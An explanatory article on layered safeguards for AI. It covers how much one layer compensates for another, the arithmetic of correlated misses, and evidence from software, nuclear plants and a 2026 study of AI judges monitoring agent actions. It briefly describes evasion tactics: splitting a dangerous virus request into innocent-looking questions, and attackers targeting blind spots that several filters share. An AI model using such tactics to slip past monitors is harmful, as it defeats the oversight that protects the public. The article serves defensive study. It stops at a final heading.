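# Layered safeguards for AI: how far one layer can make up for the failure of another

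## What are the layers, and what does it mean for one to make up for another?

Layered safeguards for AI are separate protections against the harm an AI system could do, or that people could do with it. A company trains its chatbot to refuse certain requests and puts filters around it. Lawmakers and regulators set rules for the company. Journalists and outside researchers look for problems that the company and regulators have missed, and other firms can refuse to supply services the AI system needs. None of these protections works every time. Engineers use the term "defence in depth" for combining several protections so that no single failure leads to harm. AI developers borrowed the term, and much of the reasoning behind it, from older industries such as nuclear power.

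The idea behind layered safeguards is that when one fails, the others should make up for it. Whether they do depends a good deal on which one failed and which ones remain.

### Four layers

A layer is a group of safeguards of one kind, in the hands of one kind of actor, that can fail as a group.

The technical layer is everything a developer or operator builds into or around the AI system. It includes safety training, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained towards the ones they liked. It also includes filters, which scan what users type and what the model writes back, and sandboxes, which are closed computing environments that keep an AI agent (a system that takes actions on its own, such as running code) away from the outside world. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts,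 lists 17 technical safeguards with a known limitation of each. Filters, for example, use extra computing power and miss some attacks, while a sandbox limits what an agent can do, which makes it safer but less useful.

The institutional layer consists of bodies and rules with formal authority. Inside a company, this means a safety board or a written policy on what the company must do before it releases a more dangerous model. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated such policies, called Frontier AI Safety Frameworks. Outside the company, it means regulators, auditors, courts and laws such as California's SB 53, which sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting.

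Civil society works by informing, persuading and embarrassing the people who have authority over AI developers. A journalist can publish a leaked memo, an outside researcher can find and report a way around a filter, and an employee can warn the public, but none of them can order a developer to do anything.

The infrastructure layer consists of the services that AI runs on or acts through and the companies that operate them: chip makers, cloud providers, app stores, code repositories, and firms that make DNA to order. Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take down models modified for harmful purposes. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want states to track advanced AI chips, partly through features that reveal a chip's location. They also point to DNA firms that screen orders for known pathogens as an example for AI companies to follow.

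The layers overlap. Hugging Face is infrastructure, yet its terms of service work much like a regulation. An engineer who leaks her employer's document acts as part of civil society, but the law that protects her from dismissal is institutional. Bengio and colleagues class tools that check which computations a chip is running as technical safeguards, though a data centre may well operate them. The AI company itself is hard to place because its safety board belongs to the institutional layer and its filters to the technical one, but the same management pays for both.

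### One harmful request

Suppose that a man with some laboratory training asks a chatbot for help in making a dangerous virus. (The case is invented; the safeguards in it are real.)

The model refuses because its developer trained it to. This is prevention, and it probably stops most such requests. The man then breaks his question into small, innocent-looking ones and spreads them over several conversations, a trick that Bengio and colleagues list among those that still sometimes work. Prevention has failed, but the technical layer also includes detection. A monitor that looks across conversations may connect the questions, and the developer can then close the account. The monitor may miss him too.

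No regulator is present during the conversation. The institutional layer may have acted earlier, when the company's own policy called for stronger safeguards before release, and it may act again later, when the company has to report a serious incident and the authorities investigate. Civil society isn't present either, though an outside researcher might happen on the same trick a month later and report it. The developer would then train the model to resist the trick, which would help against later attackers but not against this one, who already has his answers.

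He still needs DNA, but the firm he orders it from screens the sequence, recognises it and refuses the order. This is containment, because it stops a failure that has already happened from turning into an outbreak. If he finds a firm that does not screen, only public health measures remain. These are detection networks and quarantine to limit the spread, then stockpiled vaccines and medicines to help repair the damage.

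Only two of the layers dealt with this man's request while it was under way. The other two shaped the conditions beforehand or fixed problems afterwards. So the layers do not form a sequence in which each one handles only what the previous one let through.

### Words for failure and backup

A single-layer failure is the loss of one layer's protection while the others are still in place. The loss can be complete, as when a company turns off its monitoring, but more often it is partial. Every safeguard has a miss rate, the share of harmful cases it fails to stop, and a layer can weaken as its safeguards' miss rates slowly rise, without anyone deciding to remove it.

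Redundancy means having more than one safeguard that can do the same job, such as two filters in a row. But if both filters come from the same supplier and were trained on the same examples, wording that gets past one will probably get past the other. The remedy is diversity, which means making redundant safeguards differ in method, supplier or staff so that they do not fail for the same reason.

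Diversity among safeguards protects against two related problems. A common-cause failure is one event or flaw that disables several safeguards at once, such as a power cut that shuts down both a filter and the monitor behind it. Correlated failure is a statistical pattern in which two safeguards miss the same cases more often than they would by chance. A common cause produces this pattern, but so do cases that are hard for every safeguard to catch.

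When a layer fails, the remaining layers compensate by preventing, limiting or repairing the harm it let through. Compensation is full if it covers everything the failed layer would have stopped, and partial if it covers only some of the cases or some of the harm. When the DNA firm refused the order, it compensated fully for the chatbot's safeguards in that one case. Across all the cases those safeguards handle, the firm compensates only partially, because someone who tricks the chatbot into writing malware never orders DNA.

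Compensation is asymmetric when layer A makes up for the loss of layer B better than B makes up for the loss of A. For example, the DNA firm's screening can catch a customer whom the chatbot's filters missed, but if the firm stops screening, the filters can't stop a customer who never used a chatbot.

### Where the idea comes from

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body. Its report *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) repeats a rule from an earlier INSAG report that all safety activities, whether they concern organisation, behaviour or equipment, should have overlapping layers of provisions, so that any failure "would be compensated for or corrected" without harm to individuals or the public.

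This standard is demanding because it asks for full compensation and applies to people and organisations as much as to pumps and valves. INSAG arranged the provisions in five successive levels, from careful design to emergency response outside the plant, and gave prevention priority over limiting damage. A plant that has already left its normal state tends to perform worse, so measures used at that point are generally less effective and harder to predict. INSAG also called the independence of the levels a key element, and noted that a fire, flood or earthquake can threaten it by starting an accident and disabling the means of coping with it at the same time.

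The operator of a power plant can design most of the levels together and check that they fit, but nobody designed the four layers around AI as a set.

The best-known picture of layered safeguards is the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error. Each protection is a slice of cheese, and the holes are the conditions in which that protection fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) explains that an accident normally happens only if the holes in all the slices line up. An organisation can therefore have defects in every one of its protections for years without an accident, and then have one even though no single protection has become much worse.

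The Swiss cheese picture does not show how the holes arose, whether a hole in one slice makes a hole in the next more likely, or how the slices change one another, as when a regulator inspects a company less often because its filters seem to work well. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, counts the Swiss cheese model among the older ideas that safety science has moved beyond, on the grounds that it treats failure as random. On this view, risk arises from the structure of the whole system, and people who want to reduce it should work at the points where that structure makes their effort effective. The objection seems fair to the picture but less fair to the principle of layering, because INSAG told engineers to make its levels independent and did not assume that they would be.

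### How AI safety took it up

Several fields had versions of layered safeguards before AI did. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) gives the examples of "layers of prevention analysis" in chemical plants and the "web of prevention" in biosecurity. It recommends the approach for the most advanced AI systems partly as a buffer against uncertainty, because it makes little sense to put all resources into the first line of defence if nobody knows which risk will materialise.

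The *International AI Safety Report* series, which governments started after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, has included the idea from the beginning. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) suggested multiple "independent and overlapping" layers, so that if one fails the others still work. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), kept that wording and added a comparison with preventing infectious disease. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing each let some infections through, but together they reduce the risk substantially.

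*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025) reported that developers were adopting the recommended defence in depth. It drew the layers as slices of cheese, in the order of a model's life: safer training, then filters and similar guards in the product, then monitoring after release, and finally society's ability to resist harm, recover from it and adapt. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe a combination of technical, organisational and societal measures, which is close to the four layers described above. They add that defence in depth mainly addresses accidents, malfunctions and misuse, and may do less about systemic risks, such as the effects of AI on employment.

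OpenAI has been the most explicit of the developers about defence in depth. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* lists the approach as one of five core principles and names aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles as the fields it draws on. The company wants to stack defences so that "all of them would need to fail" before an incident occurs. In an October 2025 livestream, it divided safety into five layers, running from the model's values outwards to "systemic safety", according to the LessWrong post *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research safety*. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a new model after several incidents and had rebuilt the safety system around defence in depth, with monitors that follow whole sequences of actions, not only single steps. Dung and Mai note that Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on its technical approach to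 safety also appeals to defence in depth in the context of misuse.

These company documents use "layer" in a narrower sense. OpenAI's examples are several kinds of training, along with monitoring, information security and gathering intelligence from open sources. Nearly all of these belong to the technical layer in the four-layer scheme. A company with ten technical safeguards has plenty of redundancy, but we can't tell from that number what would happen if the company as a whole stopped taking care. OpenAI does look beyond the company in *Our principles*, where it expects periods in which it will need to work with governments and international agencies on serious safety problems before it goes further.

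### The hope and the doubt

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) states the hopeful claim most plainly. It says that safety culture, red teaming (asking people to attack a system in order to find its faults), anomaly detection, information security and transparency would together make a system in which "the strengths of one layer compensate for the weaknesses of another". If that is right, several unreliable safeguards can keep the overall risk low, as long as they have different weaknesses.

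That condition may not hold. An attacker can look for the holes in each layer, and Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attacks made specifically to break each layer defeated several layers together. Layers may also fail together without an attacker. Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety techniques against seven general conditions under which such techniques might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these conditions, though with notable variation. If every technique failed in exactly the same circumstances, a second technique would add nothing to the first.

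Dung and Mai think layering is clearly better than searching for one dependable solution. Their analysis is theoretical and deliberately limited to ways of training and designing models. It leaves out monitoring, testing and governance, which they consider promising additions because they work so differently, so it doesn't establish how much a filter and a regulator, for example, have in common. One of the seven conditions does seem able to affect more than one layer. This is an unwillingness to accept the "safety tax", the loss of performance or money that a safer system may involve. A company in a hurry may skimp on training its model to be safe, and the same hurry can affect its safety board, or a government that wants to host the company's next data centre.

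## How much protection does an extra layer add?

Layers that share a weakness protect less than one would expect from their separate records. How much less depends on how often each layer misses a harmful case and how often they miss the same ones. Reliability engineers worked out how to calculate this for nuclear plants and aircraft software, and most of their arithmetic applies to any pair of safeguards.

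### Multiplying miss rates

If the first layer misses a share p₁ of harmful cases and the second misses a share p₂, the share that gets past both is p₁ × p₂, provided the layers fail independently. This means the second layer is equally likely to miss a harmful case whether or not the first missed it. Two such layers that each miss 10% let through 1%, and a third independent layer with the same miss rate reduces this to 0.1%.

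Dung and Mai use this product rule to compare one safety technique that fails one time in a hundred with ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the ten fail independently, and harm occurs only when all of them fail, the chance of harm is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is one in ten, and the single technique is ten times safer. The number of techniques and their individual failure rates are the same in both cases, so these alone do not determine how safe the combination is.

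The product rule also assumes that every layer has some chance of catching the case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) models an insurance company's AI assistant using made-up detection rates. In the model, a crude attempt to override the assistant's instructions succeeds 40% of the time against the AI model alone, and 6% of the time with input and output filters added. But an employee's request for a file she has no right to see gets past the AI model and both filters every time, because none of them checks who may read what. The only layer that protects against such requests is a check on document permissions, which misses 2% of them.

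### When misses coincide

Most real pairs of layers probably lie somewhere between complete independence and complete overlap. Statisticians use the phi coefficient, φ, to measure how strongly two yes-or-no outcomes go together. It is 0 if the layers fail independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same cases. It is negative if a miss by one makes a miss by the other less likely. The share of cases that both layers miss is

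p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the product rule, and the second is the correction for coincidence, which statisticians call the covariance. The square root comes from the standard deviation (a measure of how much an outcome varies), which is √(p(1 − p)) for an outcome with probability p. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives the same equation in covariance form for two versions of a computer program.

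For two layers that each miss 10%, the second term is φ × 0.09. If φ = 0.43, a moderate correlation chosen only for illustration, this term is about 0.039, and the joint miss rate rises from 1% to about 4.9%. The second layer then misses almost half of the cases that got past the first, although it misses only one in ten overall. A developer who tested the two layers separately could not detect this.

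A weak correlation between two layers' misses raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the layers are good. At φ = 0.1, two layers that each miss 10% jointly miss 1.9%, about double the 1% that the product rule predicts. Two layers that each miss 1% jointly miss about 0.11%, about eleven times the predicted 0.01%.

### One cause, several failures

Engineers often start with common causes when explaining why failures coincide. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, define a common-cause failure by a shared cause and a "coupling mechanism" that connects the components to it. If a supplier sends out a faulty update and two filters both install it automatically, the fault is the shared cause and the automatic installation is the coupling mechanism. A company that can't prevent its supplier's mistakes can still break the coupling by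 updating one filter a week after the other.

The beta factor, β, is the share of a layer's failures that come from a common cause. According to the software manual PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, this is the most basic model of its kind, and it assumes that the common cause makes every component in the group fail at once. A layer with miss rate p then has two kinds of failure. A part βp is common to all the layers and the rest, (1 − β)p, is its own. The chance that n layers all fail is roughly

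βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Suppose that each layer fails one time in a hundred (p = 0.01) and that a tenth of those failures have a cause common to all layers (β = 0.1). Two layers then fail together with probability 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.0011. A third layer barely lowers this, to 0.001 + 0.009³, or about 0.0010, whereas it would make joint failure a hundred times rarer if the layers failed independently. More layers can't bring the probability below 0.001, because they don't reduce common-cause failures. Halving β would lower the probability for two layers to about 0.0006, which no number of extra layers could do at the original β.

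The beta-factor model is crude, because a real common cause may disable two layers out of three and leave the last one working. Kelly and Hemphill compared several ways of estimating common-cause failures on simulated plant data and found the beta factor conservative, meaning that it tends to overstate the danger. The model also requires a value for β, which has to come from records of past failures. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, dates the nuclear industry's guidelines on the subject to the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. Even in that industry the data are sparse, so an AI developer would probably have to guess the value.

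### Hard cases are enough

The obvious remedy for common causes of failure is to have separate teams build the layers without sharing code, in the hope that the product rule will then hold. In the early 1980s, many software engineers tried this by having several teams write the same program without talking to each other. They expected the programs' mistakes to be unrelated.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a report for the American space agency NASA, proved that this does not follow. They gave every input x a difficulty, θ(x), which is the chance that a program picked at random from all those the teams might have written fails on x. Two programs written independently then both fail on x with probability θ(x)². To get the overall rate of joint failure, take the average of θ² over all the inputs:

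average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the product rule again. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, even programs written in complete isolation fail together more often than the product rule predicts.

If one program fails on an input, that input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

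Differences in how hard harmful requests are to recognise can greatly reduce the protection an extra filter adds. Suppose nine in ten harmful requests are easy to recognise and a filter misses only 1% of them, but it misses 91% of the hard ones. On average, it misses 10%. If a second filter is built independently but has the same strengths and weaknesses, both will miss an easy request only once in 10,000 times, but a hard one 83% of the time. Together they miss 8.3% of all harmful requests, whereas multiplying their average miss rates would give 1%. A third filter lowers the figure to 7.5%, and ten filters still miss 3.9%, compared with the one in ten billion that multiplication would give. Nearly all the requests that get through are hard ones. Improving two filters until each missed half of the hard requests would lower their joint miss rate to 2.5%, which is better than using ten of the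 original filters.

Eckhardt and Lee's example used much less variation in difficulty than this. They assumed that on about 99% of inputs no program would ever fail, and that even on the hardest inputs only one program in ten would. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take five programs if they failed independently, but seventeen with this variation in difficulty.

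Some inputs can defeat similar AI safeguards at more than one layer. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of Telugu, an Indian language, written in Latin letters. If an input filter can't interpret this text, a similar output filter can't either.

The theory's main weakness is that nobody can observe θ. Estimating it for a single request would require a large collection of independently built filters, which a developer with two filters doesn't have. The results are also averages over all the programs that might have been written, as Littlewood and colleagues stress in their 2001 review, so a particular pair may do much better or much worse. The theory therefore can't give the joint miss rate of two actual safeguards, but it does show that layers built by different people don't necessarily fail independently.

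### Methods with different blind spots

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both teams find the same things difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. If the teams have to use different methods, A and B, each method has its own difficulty for every case, θ_A and θ_B, and the joint failure rate becomes

(average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

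Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than it would if the two methods failed independently.

Suppose the two filters from the last example differ in which requests are hard for them, with no request hard for both. Each filter still misses 91% of the tenth of requests that are hard for it and 1% of the rest, or 10% overall. Together they miss only 0.19% of requests. When the same tenth was hard for both, they missed 8.3%, more than forty times as much.

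In an experiment on railway signalling, two methods of finding faults did better together on one program than they would have if their misses were independent. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) analysed data from computer science students who looked for eight planted faults in each of two signalling programs. Some students read the code and others tested the program by running it. In one program, only 15% of the code readers missed a particular fault, but 94% of the testers missed it. For that program, one reader and one tester together would miss 17.9% of faults on average, compared with 21.7% if their misses were independent. Two readers would miss 25.3%, and reading was the better method to use twice. For the other program, a reader and a tester would miss 19.9%, very slightly more than the 19.4% expected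 under independence but still less than two readers would miss. Because the experiment used students and only sixteen faults, it is evidence that better-than-independent pairs exist, but weak evidence of how common they are.

Littlewood and colleagues doubted in 2001 that programs written to the same specification could be shown to have this property, and suggested that it might prove "little more than an interesting mathematical curiosity". In the paper on railway signalling, they had been more hopeful about methods of finding faults. AI safeguards seem closer to these methods, because a filter, a monitor and an outside researcher all look for harmful cases among harmless ones, and they look in different places.

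Two methods can be worth combining even if together they do no better than they would if they failed independently. If two methods do equally well when each is used twice, using each once is always better than using either twice, as long as some cases are harder for one method than for the other. But if the second method is much weaker, adding it can be worse than repeating the first. A filter that has unusual strengths but misses most things may add less than a second version of a good method built by another team.

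### How chemical engineers count layers

Chemical engineers use layer of protection analysis to decide whether a plant has enough safeguards without knowing φ, β or θ. They estimate how often an initiating event happens, such as a loss of cooling water to a reactor, and multiply that frequency by each protective layer's probability of failing when needed. They then compare the result, which is usually accurate only to within about a factor of ten, with the accident frequency the company will tolerate.

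Most of the work goes into deciding what may count as a layer. An independent protection layer has to pass three tests:

- It must be effective, which means that it can stop the accident by itself, from noticing the problem to acting on it in time.
- It must be independent of the initiating event and of every other layer that the engineers count.
- It must be auditable, so that somebody can check by inspection or testing that it works as often as the engineers claim.

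Staff training and written procedures usually don't count as separate layers of protection, because their role is to keep the other layers working. By that standard, an AI company's safety policy wouldn't count either until it produced something an outsider could test.

Suppose a plant's cooling fails once in ten years. The plant has an alarm that tells an operator to act, an automatic shutdown and a relief valve, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the expected frequency of an accident is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 a year, or once in 10,000 years. But if the alarm and the shutdown read the same temperature sensor, neither will react when it sticks. The two then count as only one layer, and the frequency rises to once in 1,000 years. The true frequency is probably somewhere between these figures, because an alarm can also fail for reasons other than the sensor. Counting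 the two as one layer is the cautious choice, equivalent to setting β to 1.

Nuclear plant designers try to keep safety layers from failing together. According to Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, nuclear protection systems commonly have parallel channels of different design, each of which takes in its own plant data and can shut down the reactor by itself. If an AI company's filter and monitor read the same conversation log, both will miss anything the log leaves out.

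Multiplying the layers' failure rates greatly reduces the testing needed, which is part of its appeal, but it is valid only if the layers fail independently. A standard calculation, set out in a review by Littlewood and colleagues, requires about 4,600 trials without a failure for 99% confidence that a system fails no more than one time in 1,000. For one time in ten, it requires only 44. An engineer can therefore test three layers 44 times each, multiply their failure rates, and claim a rate of one in 1,000 after 132 trials. If the layers aren't independent, those trials don't support the claim, and the engineer has to test the layers together.

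### The cost in false alarms

A layer can also stop things it should let through. If either of two filters can block a request, a legitimate request has to get past both. If each filter wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate requests, the two together let through 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of them and block the other 9.75%. Ten such filters would block 40%. Darapaneni and colleagues make the same calculation in their model of the insurer's assistant, where two filters block 4.9% of legitimate requests, and they expect filters that handle several languages to do worse.

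False alarms matter a lot when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and each filter misses 10% of harmful requests and blocks 5% of legitimate ones. The first filter misses ten harmful requests. A second, independent filter stops nine of those ten but blocks about 47,500 more legitimate requests. If the two filters' misses are correlated at φ = 0.43, the second stops only five and blocks about as many legitimate requests.

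If two filters wrongly flag the same innocent requests, adding the second inconveniences few additional users. Overlap in misses, by contrast, limits the protection the second filter adds, so the worst pair is one with overlapping misses but different false alarms.

An operator who finds the false alarm rate too high can block only the requests that both filters flag. If the filters' errors are independent, this cuts false alarms to 0.25%, but a harmful request now gets through if either filter misses it. That happens 19% of the time, which is worse than with one filter alone. The operator can also make each filter less sensitive, but then the miss rates that justified the second filter no longer apply. Some of the protection that an extra layer adds on paper may be lost this way without anyone intending it.

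### Adversaries don't choose at random

These miss rates are averages over whatever cases happen to arrive. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a program's reliability is always specific to a particular environment and may be quite different in another. This is manageable for a reactor, because cooling pump failures aren't deliberately timed for when the alarm is broken. But a person who wants to misuse an AI system looks for weaknesses in its safeguards, which changes the mix of cases they have to deal with.

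The two filters from the earlier examples show how much this can matter. In every row of the table, each filter misses 10% of harmful requests on average.

| Which requests are hard? | Both miss a request arriving at random | Both miss a request from the weakest spot |
|---|---|---|
| All are equally hard | 1% | 1% |
| Each filter has its own hard tenth | 0.19% | 0.91% |
| Both filters have the same hard tenth | 8.3% | 83% |

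An attacker who has found the tenth of requests that are hard for both filters gets past both 83% of the time, ten times the average rate. More filters of the same kind would slow this attacker down only a little. If the filters have different weaknesses, the attacker gets past both at most 0.91% of the time. That is almost five times the average for such filters, but still below the 1% expected if the filters failed independently. Diversity therefore helps more against attackers than against accidents. To learn how well two layers protect against attack, a developer should look for the requests they handle worst together.

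The averages still have some use, because attackers rarely know in advance where the gap is, and someone who makes a single clumsy attempt will face odds close to the average. Skill, patience, repetition and help from others move an attacker towards the right-hand column. Even with a joint miss rate of 1% on every request, someone who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If a monitor detects the failed attempts and the developer cuts the person off after ten, the chance falls below 10%, provided that the person can't start again under another name.

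## Do safeguards fail independently when this is measured?

Safeguards of the same kind usually fail together more often than the product rule predicts. Researchers have found this in computer programs, in backup equipment at nuclear plants and, in 2026, in AI models that check the actions of AI agents. The 2026 study found no detectable link between the misses of two very different safeguards, but that result should be read with more caution.

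### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In the best-known test, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and checked the results against a separate program that had already come through several million tests.

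Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, when less than one such input would be expected, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

Writing programs on opposite sides of the country did not prevent them from failing on the same inputs. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from Irvine failed on all of them.

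Some joint failures came from people making the same mistake. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct on paper but can go wrong when a computer rounds numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Roughly half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs.

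### The argument over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of writing several versions of a program, and three of his former students objected to the study. They argued that the programmers had worked too casually and tested too little, and that the task was too small to allow real diversity. They said a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults beforehand, and that identical faults were rare in their own study of six programs.

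In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted identical faults but hadn't tested whether the programs failed independently. A low number of identical faults doesn't show independence, since seemingly unrelated faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA specification was also much longer because it prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. As for quality, Knight and Leveson's programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, although they conceded that the inputs in that experiment may have been unusually hard.

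The most convincing part of their answer is a separate experiment led by NASA, with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs. The programmers followed a method close to the one the critics recommended, and the results again ruled out independent failures. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports the experiment and was co-authored by one of the critics, John Kelly.

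Extra versions were still useful. In Knight and Leveson's data, a majority vote among three programs failed on about 0.004% of inputs, some 17 times less often than the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed more than 600 times less often than the average single program. An engineer who relied on the product rule would therefore have greatly overestimated the system's safety.

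Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied. The programs were only a few hundred lines long, and most of the students had little professional experience. But it isn't obvious that professionals would do better, since one participant with more than ten years of experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a student who had none. At the reliability that aircraft need, experiments may never settle whether programs fail independently, because failures are too rare to observe in any practical number of tests. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at that level.

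The question has become practical again. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that cost used to be the main obstacle to producing many versions of a program, and that language models have made it cheap. But versions from a single language model may well have more in common than Knight and Leveson's, which came from 27 different people.

### Pumps and diesel generators

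Nuclear plants have recorded equipment failures for decades, and Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database of common-cause failures for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. According to *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2021), the database includes an event only if two or more components in the same system at the same plant fail or deteriorate within a short time, with a shared cause and a coupling mechanism. It excludes events in which the components stopped because something outside them failed, so it understates how often components stop working at the same time.

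Emergency diesel generators supply electricity when a nuclear plant loses its connection to the grid, and plants have more than one in case one fails. Idaho National Laboratory's *Emergency Diesel Generator Insights* (2003) covers 138 common-cause events among these generators. The failure was complete in 22 of these events (16%), almost complete in 42, and partial in 74. An international database described by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2021) contains 224 such events from 1977 to 2012.

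These percentages are easy to misread. They describe how severe common-cause events were once they had happened, and don't reveal what share of all generator failures had a common cause. To estimate that share, engineers use alpha factors, which are a more detailed version of the beta factor. For a group of identical components, the alpha factor αₖ is

αₖ = (failure events that disabled exactly k components) / (all failure events in the group)

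*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that when motor-driven pumps in a pair fail to start, 1.07% of failure events disable both pumps (the parameter α₂). The share is about 1.5% for design faults, 1.9% for human error and 3.5% for environmental causes such as heat or debris, which can easily reach both pumps.

Even this small share matters when the pumps are reliable. Suppose each pump fails to start one time in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both would fail one time in a million. If one failure event in a hundred disables both, they fail together about one time in 50,000, or twenty times as often.

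American plants had about 33 common-cause events a year between 1997 and 2001, but about three a year between 2017 and 2020. The decline is good for the plants, but it makes the shares harder to estimate. The engineers start with a general estimate based on many kinds of equipment and adjust it using the failures recorded for one kind. The fewer failures there are, the more the result depends on the general estimate. Ma and colleagues expect that they may need a new method.

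Nuclear data are a better guide to two copies of one AI filter than to a filter and a human reviewer, because the alpha factors describe similar components. Engineers generally leave components that are different enough out of the group. Kelly and Hemphill warn that components from different manufacturers can still share a design, and the same problem occurs with language models.

### One rule filter and four AI judges

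An AI agent can delete a database with a single command, so a company may have another program check each action before the agent carries it out. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested five such checks on 1,119 written examples of agent actions. One was a rule filter, which compares the text of an action with 174 fixed patterns. The other four were "judges", general-purpose language models that read the action and give a verdict. Three came from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

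Of the labeled examples, 560 were actions that a check should block. Yang counted how many of these each check missed and how many both checks in each pair missed. A check could also refer an action to a human reviewer. Yang scored the results twice, once counting referrals as catches and once as misses, because the experiment had no human reviewer.

When referrals count as catches, two of the Anthropic judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did, nearly five times as many. The rule filter alone did slightly worse, missing 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the filter and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

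Yang turns such results into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers, all with the same typical miss rate, that would let through as much as the real combination did. If P is the share of cases that every layer missed and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates (for two layers, the square root of the product), then

n = ln P / ln g

For the two judges, P is 0.052 and g is 0.105, so n is about 1.3, meaning that together they give about as much protection as 1.3 independent layers. For the rule filter and the judge, n is about 2.06, which is as good as two independent layers.

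A score of 1 means complete overlap only if the layers have equal miss rates. If one layer is much better than the other, it beats their average by itself, so the score is above 1 even if the weaker layer adds nothing. Yang therefore reports each score next to the minimum possible for those miss rates. For two judges, this minimum was never above 1.17 under the stricter scoring, which counts referrals as misses, as the table below does.

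| Checks used together | Dangerous actions missed by all of them (of 560) | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 27 to 53 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| Three Anthropic judges | 32 | 1.46 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rule filter and one judge | 7 to 14 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| Rule filter and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 |

The rule filter paired with any one judge missed fewer dangerous actions than all four judges used together. If the four judges had failed independently, probably no action would have got past all of them.

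Using judges from different companies helped very little. Pairs that included OpenAI's judge scored slightly higher than pairs of Anthropic judges, but Yang had no record of which version of OpenAI's model was used or with what settings. A fifth judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, overlapped with the others about as much as the Anthropic judges overlapped with each other. The pair of DeepSeek's and OpenAI's judges scored 1.26 on the part of the data that DeepSeek's judge covered.

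### Why a more accurate layer may add nothing

Yang's results suggest that adding the check with the lowest miss rate can be a mistake. For each of the four possible groups of three judges, Yang counted the actions the group missed that an added check caught. Across the four groups, the fourth judge caught a total of 22 and the rule filter caught 86, although their separate miss rates were almost the same. When referrals are scored as catches, the totals are closer, at 21 and 31.

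Extra rules for cloud services improved the rule filter by the usual measure, reducing its own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they didn't catch any action that a group of three judges had missed. By contrast, a crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions but still caught nine that groups of judges had let through.

How much a layer adds depends on how many of the remaining cases it catches, whereas its overall miss rate mostly reflects other cases. Accuracy still matters, and the much better rule filter added nine times as much as the crude list. Yang advises choosing checks that work by different methods and then testing the whole combination.

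### How far Yang's result carries

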